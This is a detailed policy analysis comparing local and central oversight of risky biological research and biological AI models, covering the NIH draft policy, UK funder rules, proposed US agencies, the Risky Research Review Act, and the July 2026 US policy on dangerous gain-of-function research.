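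The draft policy would give institutional biosafety committees more freedom over individual projects, but it would also give NIH more power over their institutions. Institutions currently register their committees with NIH and send an update every year. Under the draft, they would instead submit a written assurance that they comply with the policy, along with information about their procedures, and NIH would approve it for up to four years. Nobody at an institution could do research covered by the policy without an approved assurance, and NIH could restrict or withdraw the assurance.

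### Why building an AI model would still not trigger review

The draft applies to biomedical research "in laboratory settings, involving biohazards". It defines laboratory research as work in facilities at one of the four biosafety levels. To count as research with biohazards, a project must pose a known or potential risk to human health and involve at least one of the following:

- a natural bacterium, virus, fungus or parasite that causes human disease;
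- a genetically modified cell, virus or organism other than a plant;
- a toxin, a prion or a similar protein;
- a cell or organism containing any of these.

A team could train a biological AI model on the most sensitive virus data in the world without needing to register the project with an institutional biosafety committee (IBC). The policy covers work with engineered DNA, which training a model doesn't involve, and a data center isn't a biosafety facility. Broadening the policy to all biohazards doesn't change this, because the new definition still requires something physical.

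The draft's definition of a novel agent gives organisms made with synthetic biology and AI as an example. If such an organism had no risk group or recommended containment, NIH itself would have to decide how to contain it. This safeguard applies before laboratory work starts, but it depends on the institutional biosafety committee recognizing that the organism is novel. When the committee asks NIH for a decision, it must describe the agent, its modifications and the planned experiments. The draft doesn't specifically ask how the agent was designed, although the committee could include this under "other pertinent information".

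The draft's method for assessing combined organisms may also work poorly for AI designs. For an organism with genetic sequences from several sources, reviewers would consider the risk group of each source, what the sequences do and how they might interact. They would start by assuming that each sequence works as it did in its original host, which is a cautious assumption for a gene copied from a known virus. But a sequence that a model wrote from scratch has no original host, so reviewers would have to rely more on predictions of what it does.

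An institution can go beyond these rules, because the draft lets it give its IBC other duties. A university could ask its IBC to review AI models without waiting for NIH. NIH also invited comments on gaps in the proposed scope, which gave the public a chance to raise the subject of AI models.

The comment period closed on October 19, 2026, and it is still unclear what NIH will change in response. NIH had already considered more than 200 comments while preparing the draft, according to its web page *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. The final policy would take effect six months after publication, so the existing Guidelines should remain in force until at least late April 2027. The think tank Brookings scheduled an event, *US biosafety policy and regulations*, for November 5.

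### Extending local review to AI

British research funders instead start with the possibility of misuse. The councils for biological science (BBSRC) and medical research (MRC), now part of the main public funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), published a joint statement on misuse in 2015. UKRI's *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse* lists advances in AI and machine learning among the reasons for revising it. The new statement came out in October 2025, according to *UKRI/BBSRC Policy Updates and UKRI Funding Service Function Changes*, a University of Nottingham notice to its researchers.

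UKRI's current *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk* dates from June 2026 and applies to everything UKRI funds. Its examples of risky research include experiments that AI designs without human intervention, unrestricted access to technologies that could enable misuse, and using computers to design or redesign the genetic features that make a microbe cause disease. A UKRI-funded team that trained a model to predict how a virus escapes immunity would have to consider these risks even if it did no laboratory work.

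UKRI's first principle is "self-governance" by researchers, their institutions and research communities. Before a project starts, they must conclude that its expected benefits significantly outweigh its risks and must consider safer ways to answer the same question. UKRI expects a formal internal risk assessment for each project and regular reviews during the work. If an experiment unexpectedly makes an organism more dangerous, the researchers must consider seeking approval again.

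UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) only encourages researchers to seek independent advice or oversight, for example from their local safety committee. In some cases, researchers could therefore end up assessing their own work largely by themselves. UKRI can prevent this by making a grant conditional on a committee's review, and its own expert reviewers also look for potential misuse. National law also governs physical work with certain dangerous organisms, so the British system is not purely local.

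Wellcome's *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy* requires institutions to have a person or committee responsible for biological risk throughout each project. Institutions must also show that they have considered how to use AI-enabled biological design tools responsibly. Wellcome, a charity and major funder of health research, will pay for dedicated staff where an institution has no established provision. This makes local review more realistic for smaller institutions, which may not have an experienced committee.

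Neither funder gives a detailed procedure for reviewing an AI model. Hattab outlines a repeated review with three phases: identification, risk-benefit analysis, and iterative review and decision. It covers models trained on biological sequences, design tools, and language models connected to laboratory automation. Hattab also gives practical advice for individual researchers and research groups as well as institutions, so much of the work can happen before a committee meets. How much AI adds to the risk of misuse remains contested, as Hattab acknowledges.

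Institutions make the best use of their position when they review a project again as it develops. The team in the previous section wants to predict how a virus escapes antibodies. Its university might approve a small model that only team members can use, then review the project again when they add unpublished measurements or plan to release the model. A government panel could also review the project repeatedly, but the university is more likely to hear that the plans have changed. If the team doesn't report the change, though, the university may not notice either, because retraining a model requires no new equipment or delivery of dangerous material.

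### Institutions as guarantors of their scientists

The proposals above concern the people who build or apply a model. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) make a separate proposal, in *Know your scientist*, for outside researchers who want to use one. Software can't reliably tell whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, so they suggest paying more attention to the person who requests it. Their proposal borrows from the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify who their clients are.

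A researcher would apply for access to a model through their university or company instead of applying directly to the host, the organization that runs the model on its servers. The institution would confirm the researcher's identity, role and purpose, and check government lists of barred people and organizations. The host would decide which institutions to trust, and could treat an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) as one sign of reliable oversight. The host would set a low bar for a small protein model and a much higher one for a model that can design whole genomes. A start-up without its own review system could find an established institution to sponsor it or pay an outside organization to vet its staff.

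The host would then screen the model's outputs and watch for suspicious patterns over time. If someone developing an influenza vaccine generated a sequence resembling a viral protein, the software would flag it, but a reviewer could easily see why they needed it. The same sequence would be harder to explain if the user had claimed to be studying mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. A person would always decide whether to suspend an account. An institution that repeatedly vouched for people who misused a model could lose access for all its researchers, and hosts could share lists of those they had excluded.

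The proposal makes good use of what universities and hosts each know. A university can find out whether an applicant really works in a vaccine laboratory, while a host can see what the applicant does with the model. Feldman and colleagues argue that hosts could adopt the proposal immediately without new laws. They compare it to the Federal Select Agent Program, in which the government decides which agents to control and screens individuals, while institutions manage access day to day. For the riskiest models, they would consider having the government vet researchers as well.

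However, a host may not learn much from the fact that an institution has an IBC. The committee reviews experiments with physical material, but neither the current NIH rules nor the draft requires anyone on it to know which AI models the institution's scientists use. A university could have an excellent IBC and still approve requests for access with little thought, so hosts would need to ask who checks those requests and what happens when a researcher's purpose changes.

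The scheme also can't control models that people run on their own computers. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a hostile state could set up a respectable-looking institution or a trusted scientist could misuse access slowly and carefully. Their proposal mainly makes misuse harder for people acting alone and easier to trace afterward.

### Whether committees reach consistent decisions

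The main objection to local review is that two committees may judge the same work differently. One respondent to ABSA International's surveys described "*wildly* different interpretations of laboratory safety" across states and types of institution, and feared that institutions with lax standards were at much higher risk of accidents even when they worked with the same agents as others. The comment received nine likes from other participants. The Congressional Research Service also found that local review programs vary widely, as the first section described.

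Neither source compares committees' decisions on the same project, so they can't show how often committees disagree. A convincing study would send identical registrations to several IBCs and record the containment level and conditions each chose. Researchers could start by comparing real decisions, since NIH has required IBCs to post their meeting minutes online since June 2025, and the draft would make them all use the same template. However, the minutes might not include enough about each laboratory to explain the differences.

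Supporters of local review reply that some decisions should differ between institutions. One committee might let an experienced team with a new safety cabinet do an experiment with a virus at BSL-2, while another might ask a team that has never handled the virus to take extra precautions. If both committees had to reach the same answer, one team would face needless restrictions or the other would have too little protection. ABSA International made a related argument when it asked for delegation criteria that reflect each institution's research and its reviewers' expertise.

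This is a good reply when committees agree about the hazard and differ about how to manage it in their own laboratories, but it doesn't excuse disagreement about the hazard itself. Under NIH's draft, committees could disagree in this way about the carrier virus with an AI-designed shell. One committee might see a disabled virus carrying a harmless marker gene and let a single member approve it. Another might decide that the shell makes it a novel agent with no established containment level, and refer it to NIH. The project could end up in the lowest tier or the highest, even if the two laboratories were identical.

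Shared rules can reduce such disagreements without taking reviews away from institutions. Under the draft, NIH would publish its decisions on lower containment, and it could do the same for AI-designed organisms. One ABSA International respondent proposed an online tool that would calculate a minimum biosafety level from an agent's properties. Committees could add precautions but couldn't go below that level, which would protect reviewers from pressure within their institutions. Another respondent wanted a database of research that NIH had already judged safe, so that others could reuse the findings.

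Local differences matter less when the project is an AI model. Universities vary in how well they protect their computers and supervise the people who use them, and a local panel is well placed to check both. But once a university publishes a model's weights, anyone can use them, however careful its own laboratories are. If one panel blocks a model's release and another approves a nearly identical model, the first panel's caution achieves very little.

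## The case for central oversight

A university panel can weigh a project's danger to the university's own staff and neighbors, but a pandemic would mostly harm people far away who had no say in the decision. Economists call this an externality. The university gains the grant and the publications, while the worst outcome would fall almost entirely on others, so it has too little reason to refuse the project. This is the main reason for wanting a central body to review the most dangerous work.

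The case for central oversight applies to the small amount of research that uses or enhances pathogens with pandemic potential. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority to Safeguard U.S. Leadership* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) calculates that even if 50 institutions started such a project every year, the projects would make up no more than 0.1% of NIH's research awards. If a pathogen can't spread widely between people, a leak would mainly endanger the laboratory and its surroundings, and a local committee has good reason to care about both.

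### Why supporters don't want to rely on institutions

Voluntary review binds only the people who agree to it. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues point out in *AI and biosecurity* (2024) that society doesn't rely on scientists' promises alone to protect research volunteers or to contain live Ebola virus. They doubt that developers of biological AI models would assess their own work adequately, because academics face pressure to publish quickly, developers often lack biosecurity expertise, and the field has no standard method. In February 2026, Jassi Pannu told Axios that there was still no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks, so some leading developers were making their best guess and voluntarily leaving out viral data.

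Many mandatory rules also miss private laboratories because they apply only to recipients of government funding. Gillum, Moritz and Koblentz (2024), in *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States*, cite an illegal biotech company in Reedley, California, that kept human pathogens under unsafe conditions and came to light only by luck. Such a company probably would not have registered with a new agency either. The case supports inspections and tracking who buys specialized equipment more than it supports another review panel.

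There is also some evidence that dangerous projects have escaped existing reviews. From 2017 the US health department had a committee to review research that could enhance potential pandemic pathogens, and by 2024 it had received only four projects. Yet in a survey of biosafety and biosecurity professionals, 53 of the 368 respondents at federally funded institutions said that their workplace did research that might produce such pathogens. The gap is large even if the survey figure is an overestimate, which Snyder and colleagues acknowledge is probable because some respondents worked at the same institution and others may have misunderstood the definition.

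This evidence is also a problem for supporters of central oversight, because the health department's committee was a central body. It could review only what the department's funding agencies referred to it. A new national reviewer would have the same weakness unless it had its own way of finding projects.

A central body could make better use of scarce experts. Few people understand both virology and machine learning. One national panel could employ several of them, while most universities would struggle to find even one. The biosafety workforce is also aging, and institutions duplicate work by each writing their own training materials.

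Finally, a single standard would make it harder to seek out a lenient panel. A university scientist can't easily take a project to another university's committee, but a company with several sites, or a team spread across several institutions, can choose where to do the risky part. How often this happens is unknown. A national standard wouldn't stop anyone from moving the work abroad, so most of the proposals below also call for international cooperation.

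A country can have strict oversight and still do productive research. In a white paper, Snyder and colleagues note that Switzerland, Canada and the United Kingdom have more unified systems than the United States and rival or exceed its research productivity. This comparison can't show that unified oversight makes laboratories safer, and Snyder and colleagues concede that there is little evidence on whether many existing safety requirements work.

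### Three designs for a US body

Gillum, Moritz and Koblentz propose a National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency. Snyder and colleagues propose an agency called the Bioresponsibility Authority in a white paper for the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill before Congress, would create a smaller body, the Life Sciences Research Security Board.

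| | National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency | Bioresponsibility Authority | Life Sciences Research Security Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Independent agency, separate from research funders | Independent agency reporting to the President | Independent agency in the executive branch |
| Membership | Expert staff; no board specified | A review panel inside the agency and an appeals board that includes outside experts | Nine members appointed by the President |
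| Main powers | Write and enforce rules, inspect laboratories, investigate incidents, review the most dangerous projects | Write and enforce rules, register and inspect laboratories, review the most dangerous projects | Approve or block federal funding and set minimum precautions |
| Research covered | All US research, including private and classified work | All US research, with similar reviews for US-funded work abroad | Federally funded research only |
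| Funding | Money from existing programs plus new resources; no figure | No figure in the executive summary | $30 million a year from 2026 to 2035 |
| AI models | Would assess the risks and benefits of in silico experiments | Would track risks from new technologies; its reviews concern biological research | Not mentioned; might cover some federally funded projects |

The agency that Gillum and colleagues describe would be by far the largest of the three. It would take over the Federal Select Agent Program, import permits for biological materials, rules for shipping infectious substances and oversight of laboratory animals. It would also keep a national register of all laboratories at the two highest biosafety levels. Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) would still review and monitor dual-use research, but the agency would decide whether the most dangerous projects could go ahead. It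 would need new legislation to cover private laboratories.

The Bioresponsibility Authority would leave even more of the review to institutions. Its own panel would review all research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, but institutions would review other dual-use research of concern and send the Authority their results. The Authority could comment on those decisions but overrule them only in extreme circumstances. Snyder and colleagues would treat most breaches as opportunities to learn, and would reserve immediate penalties for recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing. A separate office would answer researchers' questions, and anyone who followed its advice would have legal protection.

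The Senate bill would create a Board mainly to decide whether federal agencies may fund high-risk research. Applicants would have to state, under penalty of perjury, whether their project was high-risk, and the funding agency would check the answer. The Board would then have 120 days to decide by majority vote. It would consider, among other things, whether the benefits outweigh the risks and whether a safer method could achieve the same benefits. If it approved the project, it would set minimum biosafety, biosecurity and staff-vetting requirements. Applicants who knowingly gave a false answer could lose access to federal funding.

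The bill is also meant to solve the referral problem. Agencies would have to notify the Board at least 30 days before funding any life sciences research, including projects that nobody had called high-risk, and the Board could review any of them. But it could hire no more than 25 staff besides its director. Snyder and colleagues put the number of NIH research awards at more than 58,000 a year, which is over 2,300 for each of those staff. Each agency would also have to lend the Board at least one full-time employee, but the Board would still have to rely heavily on software or spot checks.

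Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the bill in March 2025. A Senate committee had backed an earlier version 8 to 1 in September 2024, according to Herrin's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research Review Act*, and it approved the new one 11 to 2 in July 2025. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar on September 17, 2025, and a companion bill was in committee in the House, according to govinfo, the federal government's document service. In June 2026, the legislative tracker Congress Docket still listed the September step as the latest action. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

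### Which designs would reach AI models

Only Gillum and colleagues expressly give their proposed agency a role in purely computational work. It would assess the risks and benefits of in silico experiments and identify ways to make them safe. The paper does not propose requiring every developer to submit a model for approval, and it gives no procedure for reviewing one.

Snyder and colleagues expect AI to make advanced biology accessible to more people and perhaps to help some of them evade DNA order screening. However, the mandatory reviews and standards in their executive summary apply to pathogen research, laboratories and DNA suppliers. The Authority would therefore have control over an AI-designed virus once a laboratory tried to make it, but perhaps not over the model that designed it. It would also study new technologies and could recommend changes to the rules.

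The Senate bill is harder to classify. It never mentions AI, and most of the precautions it lists suit a laboratory. But its definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics, and its definition of dual-use research covers information as well as materials. A federally funded team that trained a model to predict how Ebola virus escapes immunity might need approval if the Board, which has the final say on the bill's definitions, decided that the project "involved" the virus. A company that trained the same model with its own money would not need approval under any reading of the bill.

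### Mandatory tests for high-risk models

In August 2024, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues proposed central oversight of the models themselves. They wanted Congress to give a federal agency the power to test certain biological models before release and to impose safety measures if necessary. The requirements would apply to private companies as well as universities, because companies had built some of the world's leading biological models.

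The rules would have covered two kinds of model. The first kind was trained on very large amounts of biological data with enormous computing power, for example more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold taken from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. The second kind used less computing power but was trained on especially sensitive data that few people could obtain, such as new measurements linking a virus's genes to its ability to spread. Hanke and colleagues later proposed a similar data trigger, in 2026. The second category has held up better than the first, since a small model trained on sensitive data can be more worrying than a huge one trained on harmless data.

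Government testers would have checked whether a model could plausibly make a pathogen more transmissible or virulent, or help it evade immunity. Where a direct test was too dangerous, they would have used a harmless substitute, such as measuring how much of the work of building a benign virus an AI-controlled robot could do by itself. Officials would have set the thresholds in advance and presumed by default that developers could release their models openly.

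Bloomfield and colleagues also argued that screening synthetic DNA is not a substitute for regulating models, because no country legally required screening at the time and people can assemble a viral genome from short pieces of DNA that are easy to make. They also gave evidence that a national rule in the United States could have a wide effect. Of 59 publications describing biological models, 58% had at least one author there, as did 18 of the 20 models trained with the most computing power.

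The main weakness of the 2024 proposal was its timing, because a test before release comes after training, too late for the early precautions that Hanke and colleagues recommend. Such a test also can't fully predict what others will do with a published model. Within weeks of the release of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, other scientists had trained it further on a harmless family of viruses that infect humans. Bloomfield and colleagues cited this case themselves and wanted regulators to take later training into account.

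### Central rules for new pathogen data

In 2026 an overlapping group of researchers, again led by Doni Bloomfield, proposed controlling the data instead. They argue that laboratory measurements of dangerous viruses are expensive and need expertise, while computing power and code are increasingly easy to get. The proposal uses the Biosecurity Data Levels described earlier and covers only data that scientists have yet to produce.

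Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write detailed rules on which virus families, measurements and quantities of data belong at each level. Controls would start at BDL-1, with managed access and records of use. Users of BDL-2 data would need to prove their identity, and users of BDL-3 data would need approval for what they planned to do.

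Before starting an experiment, a scientist would classify the data they expect to collect, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. An institutional or regional committee would then review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The Board itself would review a small set of more worrying experiments. A scientist or committee that disagreed with a decision could appeal to an independent body, as companies can challenge some Environmental Protection Agency decisions before a tribunal.

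The right of appeal responds to a problem at NIH, whose staff decide who may use certain human genetic data. Scientists have complained that these decisions can take months and sometimes seem arbitrary, and challenging one is difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues also conclude from NIH's history that the reviewer should neither be hostile to scientists nor fund them. NIH is the world's largest funder of basic research, and it has delegated much of its oversight to committees at the institutions it funds.

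This design keeps local review but gives local reviewers much less discretion, which suits data better than laboratory work. A table of virus measurements is the same wherever it is stored, so two committees have no good reason to classify it differently.

The proposal can't do much about data that are already public, since anyone can still download thousands of viral genomes and train an open model on them. Its value therefore depends on whether future measurements will be much more useful for causing harm than existing ones, which is plausible but unproven. Secure computing systems for the most sensitive data would be expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared one that small laboratories could use.

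### Political control

A central review body could come under political pressure. A president might fill it with allies, or its members might block research in a field that had become unpopular. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that local committees are better at protecting academic freedom and limiting political interference.

The Senate bill includes rules to protect the Board's independence. The President would appoint members "without regard to political affiliation", could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty or misconduct, and would have to report those reasons to Congress within ten days. Members couldn't have worked for the federal government in the previous three years, and no more than four could have ties to a group of five agencies that includes the Defense Department and NIH's infectious disease institute. These rules offer some protection, but it would depend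 on courts being willing to enforce them against a president.

Snyder and colleagues would have their Authority report directly to the President, which would keep it away from the departments that fund research but bring it closer to the White House. They rely more on openness and appeals. The Authority would publish as much of its reasoning as privacy and security allowed, and a laboratory could challenge a decision before a separate board. The Senate bill is weaker on appeals. The head of a funding agency could ask for a meeting to discuss a refusal, but the bill provides no appeal for the scientist whose project the Board refused.

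The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* supports the bill and argues for moving final approval from NIH to a commission free of agency bias and private financial interests. An agency that funds a project does have some stake in defending it. But the scientists who know a dangerous pathogen best have usually worked on it, and the bill would treat a commission member's participation in high-risk research as a potential conflict of interest. A commission with no such conflicts could have little direct experience of the work it judges.

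### Fixed definitions and distant reviewers

David Gillum, who has worked in biosafety for more than 30 years and was first author on the 2024 agency proposal, also criticizes top-down oversight. In *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy* (Issues in Science and Technology, fall 2025), he objects that recent US measures treat review as a single hurdle at the start of a project. Executive Order 14292 restricted "dangerous gain-of-function research" without clearly defining its key terms, and he reports that some researchers responded by dropping promising work, moving it abroad or describing it vaguely to avoid review. The Senate bill would require only one of its Board's nine members to be a biosafety expert.

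Gillum gives the example of a routine experiment on the common bacterium *E. coli*. A scientist removes a gene to find out what it does, then puts it back on a small ring of DNA to confirm the result. Sometimes the bacterium grows far too many hairlike filaments on its surface, which can make bacteria better at causing disease. No checklist of dangerous organisms would have flagged the proposal. A junior scientist might see the odd-looking bacteria and not realize anything was wrong. After publication, someone else could try the same change in a more dangerous relative, such as *Salmonella*.

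The bill addresses such surprises better than Gillum's criticism suggests. If a funded project unexpectedly looked high-risk, the researchers would have to pause it within 24 hours and notify the funding agency within five days. But this wouldn't help much with the *E. coli* experiment, because the bill's definition of high-risk research generally requires a high-consequence pathogen. Somebody would also still have to notice the change. The Board could add pathogens to its list by majority vote, but usually only after somebody had recognized the danger.

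Gillum nevertheless wants a national agency. It would agree on definitions, set the same standards for universities, government and industry, train biosafety staff and collect anonymous reports of accidents and near misses. People close to the work would keep checking it from the first plan to publication. Gillum notes that some experiments now happen on laptops, and expects the agency to deal with AI-designed organisms and digital threats. This call for national leadership is consistent with Gillum's objection to distant reviewers making one early decision from a checklist.

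Gillum describes the agency as enabling safer research rather than enforcing rules, but the 2024 proposal with Moritz and Koblentz gave it strong powers to check compliance and punish violations. Scientists may be less willing to report their mistakes to an agency that can penalize them. Snyder and colleagues try to avoid this problem by having a semi-independent board collect the reports, and regulators generally couldn't use those reports as grounds for a penalty.

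The designers also disagree about how precise the rules should be. Gillum distrusts fixed lists because risks change during a project. Bloomfield and colleagues want rules for pathogen data that leave little room for local judgment, so that reviewers treat similar cases alike. Both positions are reasonable for the work they address, because a dataset's contents are mostly predictable before the experiment begins, while the behavior of an altered organism may not be. An AI model falls between the two because its training data are known in advance but its abilities are not.

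### The danger of depending on one reviewer

Central oversight could make decisions more consistent, but a mistake by a single national body could affect every laboratory in the country. The body might overlook a new kind of hazard, lose its funding or go for months without enough members to vote. If one of many local committees makes a bad decision, the others may still make good ones.

None of the three US designs relies entirely on one reviewer. Gillum and colleagues would keep local committees, and Snyder and colleagues would leave most dual-use decisions to institutions. Under the Senate bill, the funding agency would check a project before the Board saw it, and Congress's auditors would periodically examine the Board's work. For advanced AI models, the Belfer Center at Harvard suggests that the government license private auditors to enforce safeguards. Several auditors would be harder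 to disable than one agency, but developers might look for the most lenient auditor, one of the problems central oversight is supposed to solve.

The more immediate obstacle is that Congress has to act. Gillum and colleagues expect strong political resistance to any new agency, but warn that a serious laboratory accident could suddenly end that resistance and produce a hastily written law. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that NIH write the first rules for pathogen data if Congress is slow, though they would prefer not to rely on a funder. The executive branch has since created its own central panel for dangerous laboratory research, the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), which it set up by policy in July 2026 without a new law.

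## The United States' two-level review policy of July 2026

The U.S. Government policy dated July 20, 2026 combines local and central review. A panel at the researcher's own institution first analyzes a worrying project. The independent third-party review body (ITPRB), a single panel for the whole federal government, then advises the agency that would pay for the work. Some research never reaches the ITPRB because the policy forbids federal agencies to fund it. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya (2026) called this the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

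Like the NIH Guidelines, the policy is a condition of federal funding, not a law. According to a footnote, stopping such research nationwide would require further legislation.

### The ban and the category below it

Dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research is work with a biological agent that meets two conditions. It seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes, and it could have "significant negative societal consequences". The seven outcomes are:

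- making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms, whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life;
- disrupting useful immunity to the agent or weakening a vaccine against it;
- making the agent resist drugs or other treatments, or evade detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
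- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

Potential DGOF research is work that "could potentially result in" one of these outcomes and have the same kind of consequences. Federal agencies can fund it only after the ITPRB has reviewed the project to make sure it isn't DGOF research.

Neither definition refers to a list of pathogens. A biological agent is any microbe, infectious material or biological toxin that can cause harm, whether natural, engineered or synthesized. The 2024 policy applied its broader category only to specified agents and toxins. Under the new definitions, creating the *E. coli* with too many filaments in Gillum's example could count as DGOF research if the change made the bacterium dangerous enough.

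The condition about societal consequences rules out most such cases. The policy's examples of these consequences include an outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system can't function properly and a loss of trade in an important farm product. They can also come from an "information hazard", which usually means knowledge that helps somebody cause harm. A reviewer must therefore consider both what might leak from the laboratory and what readers could do with the results.

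The line between the two categories determines whether a project is reviewed or refused. ASM (2026), the professional society formerly called the American Society for Microbiology, called the distinction "ambiguous as written", and the policy's text supports that complaint. Under the policy, research has "the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", as opposed to thinking it technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy never specifies how much likelier an outcome must be before the risk is "substantial". If a virologist thinks an experiment has a one-in-twenty chance of making a virus more transmissible, they can't tell from the definitions whether the project is reviewable or banned.

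The government's own summary adds to the confusion. ASPR's *High-Risk Life Sciences Research Oversight*, a web page from the federal office for health emergencies, defines DGOF activities as those that seek, achieve or "have the potential to result in" the listed outcomes. That wording would put many potential DGOF projects in the banned category. The policy's text presumably takes precedence over the web page, but a scientist who read only the summary could easily abandon a project that was eligible for review.

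It is also unclear whether a large enough medical benefit can take a project, such as developing a vaccine, out of the banned category, or whether the benefit matters only once the project has qualified for review. The policy doesn't prohibit developing essential medical products, and under another footnote, reviewers are to weigh a contribution to countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against the possible harm. But the opening paragraph describes research whose benefits don't outweigh its risks as something nobody should do "in any circumstance".

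### From a proposal to a funding decision

Before applying for federal life sciences funding, the scientist leading a project must decide whether the proposal meets either definition and sign an attestation stating the answer. This applies to every applicant, including those who have never handled a pathogen. The institution must attest that the scientist's answer is correct, and an official it designates must certify that the application is truthful.

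If the project might meet either definition, the scientist and the institutional review entity (IRE) must complete an initial risk-benefit analysis before submitting the proposal. This is earlier than under the 2024 policy, when NIH told applicants to work with their IRE once NIH had asked for the relevant materials. The funding agency now gets a local opinion at the outset, but IREs will spend time on proposals that never come close to winning a grant.

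The agency then checks every life sciences proposal it is seriously considering. It has to look for DGOF and potential DGOF research that the scientist and the institution missed. This check addresses the referral problem that weakened the health department's old committee. The ITPRB can also audit a share of the attestations in which scientists answered no.

When the agency wants to fund a potential DGOF project, it notifies the ITPRB and asks the IRE and the scientist for a full risk-benefit assessment, which expands on the initial analysis, and a risk mitigation plan. The plan sets out how the team will change its experiments so that no DGOF research takes place, and what safeguards it will add. These safeguards could include stronger cybersecurity, limits on laboratory access, and telling a journal about the work before submitting a paper.

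The policy's definition of the plan excludes any plan for "the performance of DGOF or potential DGOF research". Taken literally, this would require the team to redesign its project until it had no potential for a dangerous outcome. The ITPRB could then recommend only projects that no longer belonged in the category it was set up to review. Yet elsewhere the policy lets agencies fund potential DGOF research after review. The CITI Program, which trains research staff in compliance, reads the definition more narrowly, to mean that a plan can't authorize DGOF research. That reading fits the rest of the policy better.

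The ITPRB considers the assessment, the plan and any other relevant information, and federal intelligence, defense and law enforcement agencies can contribute information. It should send its recommendation to the funding agency within 90 calendar days "to the extent practicable". The 90 days begin when the panel receives the materials, so the weeks or months the IRE spends preparing them don't count.

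An expedited review should take no more than 30 days. The head of a research agency can request one after consulting two senior White House officials. The project must either be critical to national security or be both a direct result of a declared health or agricultural emergency and necessary for the response. Its potential benefits must also exceed its potential risks. This requirement is awkward because the agency has to judge the benefits and risks before it can ask the ITPRB to examine them quickly.

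After the agency funds the project, the institution's IRE checks at least once a year that the team is following the plan and that the safeguards still suit the work. Any change to the plan needs the agency's approval. If the risk increases, the team must stop work and tell both the IRE and the agency, within 24 hours if the project may have become DGOF research.

Scientists whose federal grants never went to the ITPRB must also keep monitoring their projects. If one starts to look like potential DGOF research, they must halt it and begin the initial analysis with the IRE. This requirement answers much of Gillum's objection that American oversight treats review as a single step at the start, but only if someone in the laboratory recognizes that a result is dangerous.

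### Who decides and who advises

| Participant | Can decide | Can only advise or report on |
|---|---|---|
| Lead scientist | How to classify the proposal at first; when to halt the work | Risks and benefits, together with the IRE |
| Institution and its IRE | Whether to certify and submit the application; whether the team is following its plan | The full assessment, the mitigation plan and later changes to it |
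| ITPRB | Its own procedures and review criteria | Whether the agency should fund a potential DGOF project |
| Funding agency | Whether a proposal needs ITPRB review; whether to fund it; whether to accept a changed plan | Improvements to the oversight process |

The ITPRB has less power than its position above the local panels suggests. It makes a "final recommendation" to inform the agency's decision, but the policy does not oblige the agency to follow it. The CITI Program reads the policy the same way. Bhattacharya's promise of "independent, top-down assessments" accurately describes the ITPRB's assessment, but not the agency's decision that follows.

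An agency could still find the recommendation hard to ignore. It can't lawfully fund research that it accepts is DGOF, so if the ITPRB put a project in that category, the agency would have to reject the panel's reasoning before funding it. The ITPRB must also report publicly each year on its recommendations. Unlike the board in the Senate bill, however, it can't block federal funding outright. A research funder still makes the final decision, and some supporters of central oversight worry that funders are too lenient.

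An institution can refuse to submit a proposal after hearing from its IRE, and no federal body would then see it. But the IRE can't approve a potential DGOF project for federal funding, however safe it considers the work. The policy gives scientists no appeal if their project fails at either level, although the ITPRB's charter or the agencies' guidance could add one.

Much of the central control comes from writing the rules. Each funding agency issues its own guidance on roles and review standards, but the Executive Office of the President gives final clearance to all the plans. This should help universities with grants from several agencies, which would otherwise have to apply slightly different definitions to neighboring laboratories.

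### Progress against the deadlines

The policy is dated July 20, but the White House released it on July 28, and not everyone counts its timetable from the same day. In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, a summary for a federation of biology societies, Cobb (2026) counts from the release. Under the policy's wording, the timetable runs from its "issuance", which makes July 20 the more natural starting point.

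| What is due | Days allowed | Counted from July 20 | Counted from July 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ITPRB | 90 | October 18, 2026 | October 26, 2026 |
| Agency guidance for institutions; lists of foreign entities of concern | 120 | November 17, 2026 | November 25, 2026 |
| IREs and training at institutions; new terms in federal awards | 180 | January 16, 2027 | January 24, 2027 |

The policy's introduction allows 180 days for the agencies' guidance, but its section on implementation allows 120. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice published on the day of the policy's release, uses 120 days.

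By early December 2026, the deadlines for the ITPRB and the 120-day guidance had passed on either count. It isn't clear whether the government met them. The policy was itself late, so further delay would not be surprising. In its July notice, NIH kept all projects already flagged as potential DGOF research on hold until both the review body and the guidance were in place. Without them, the procedure described above cannot be carried out.

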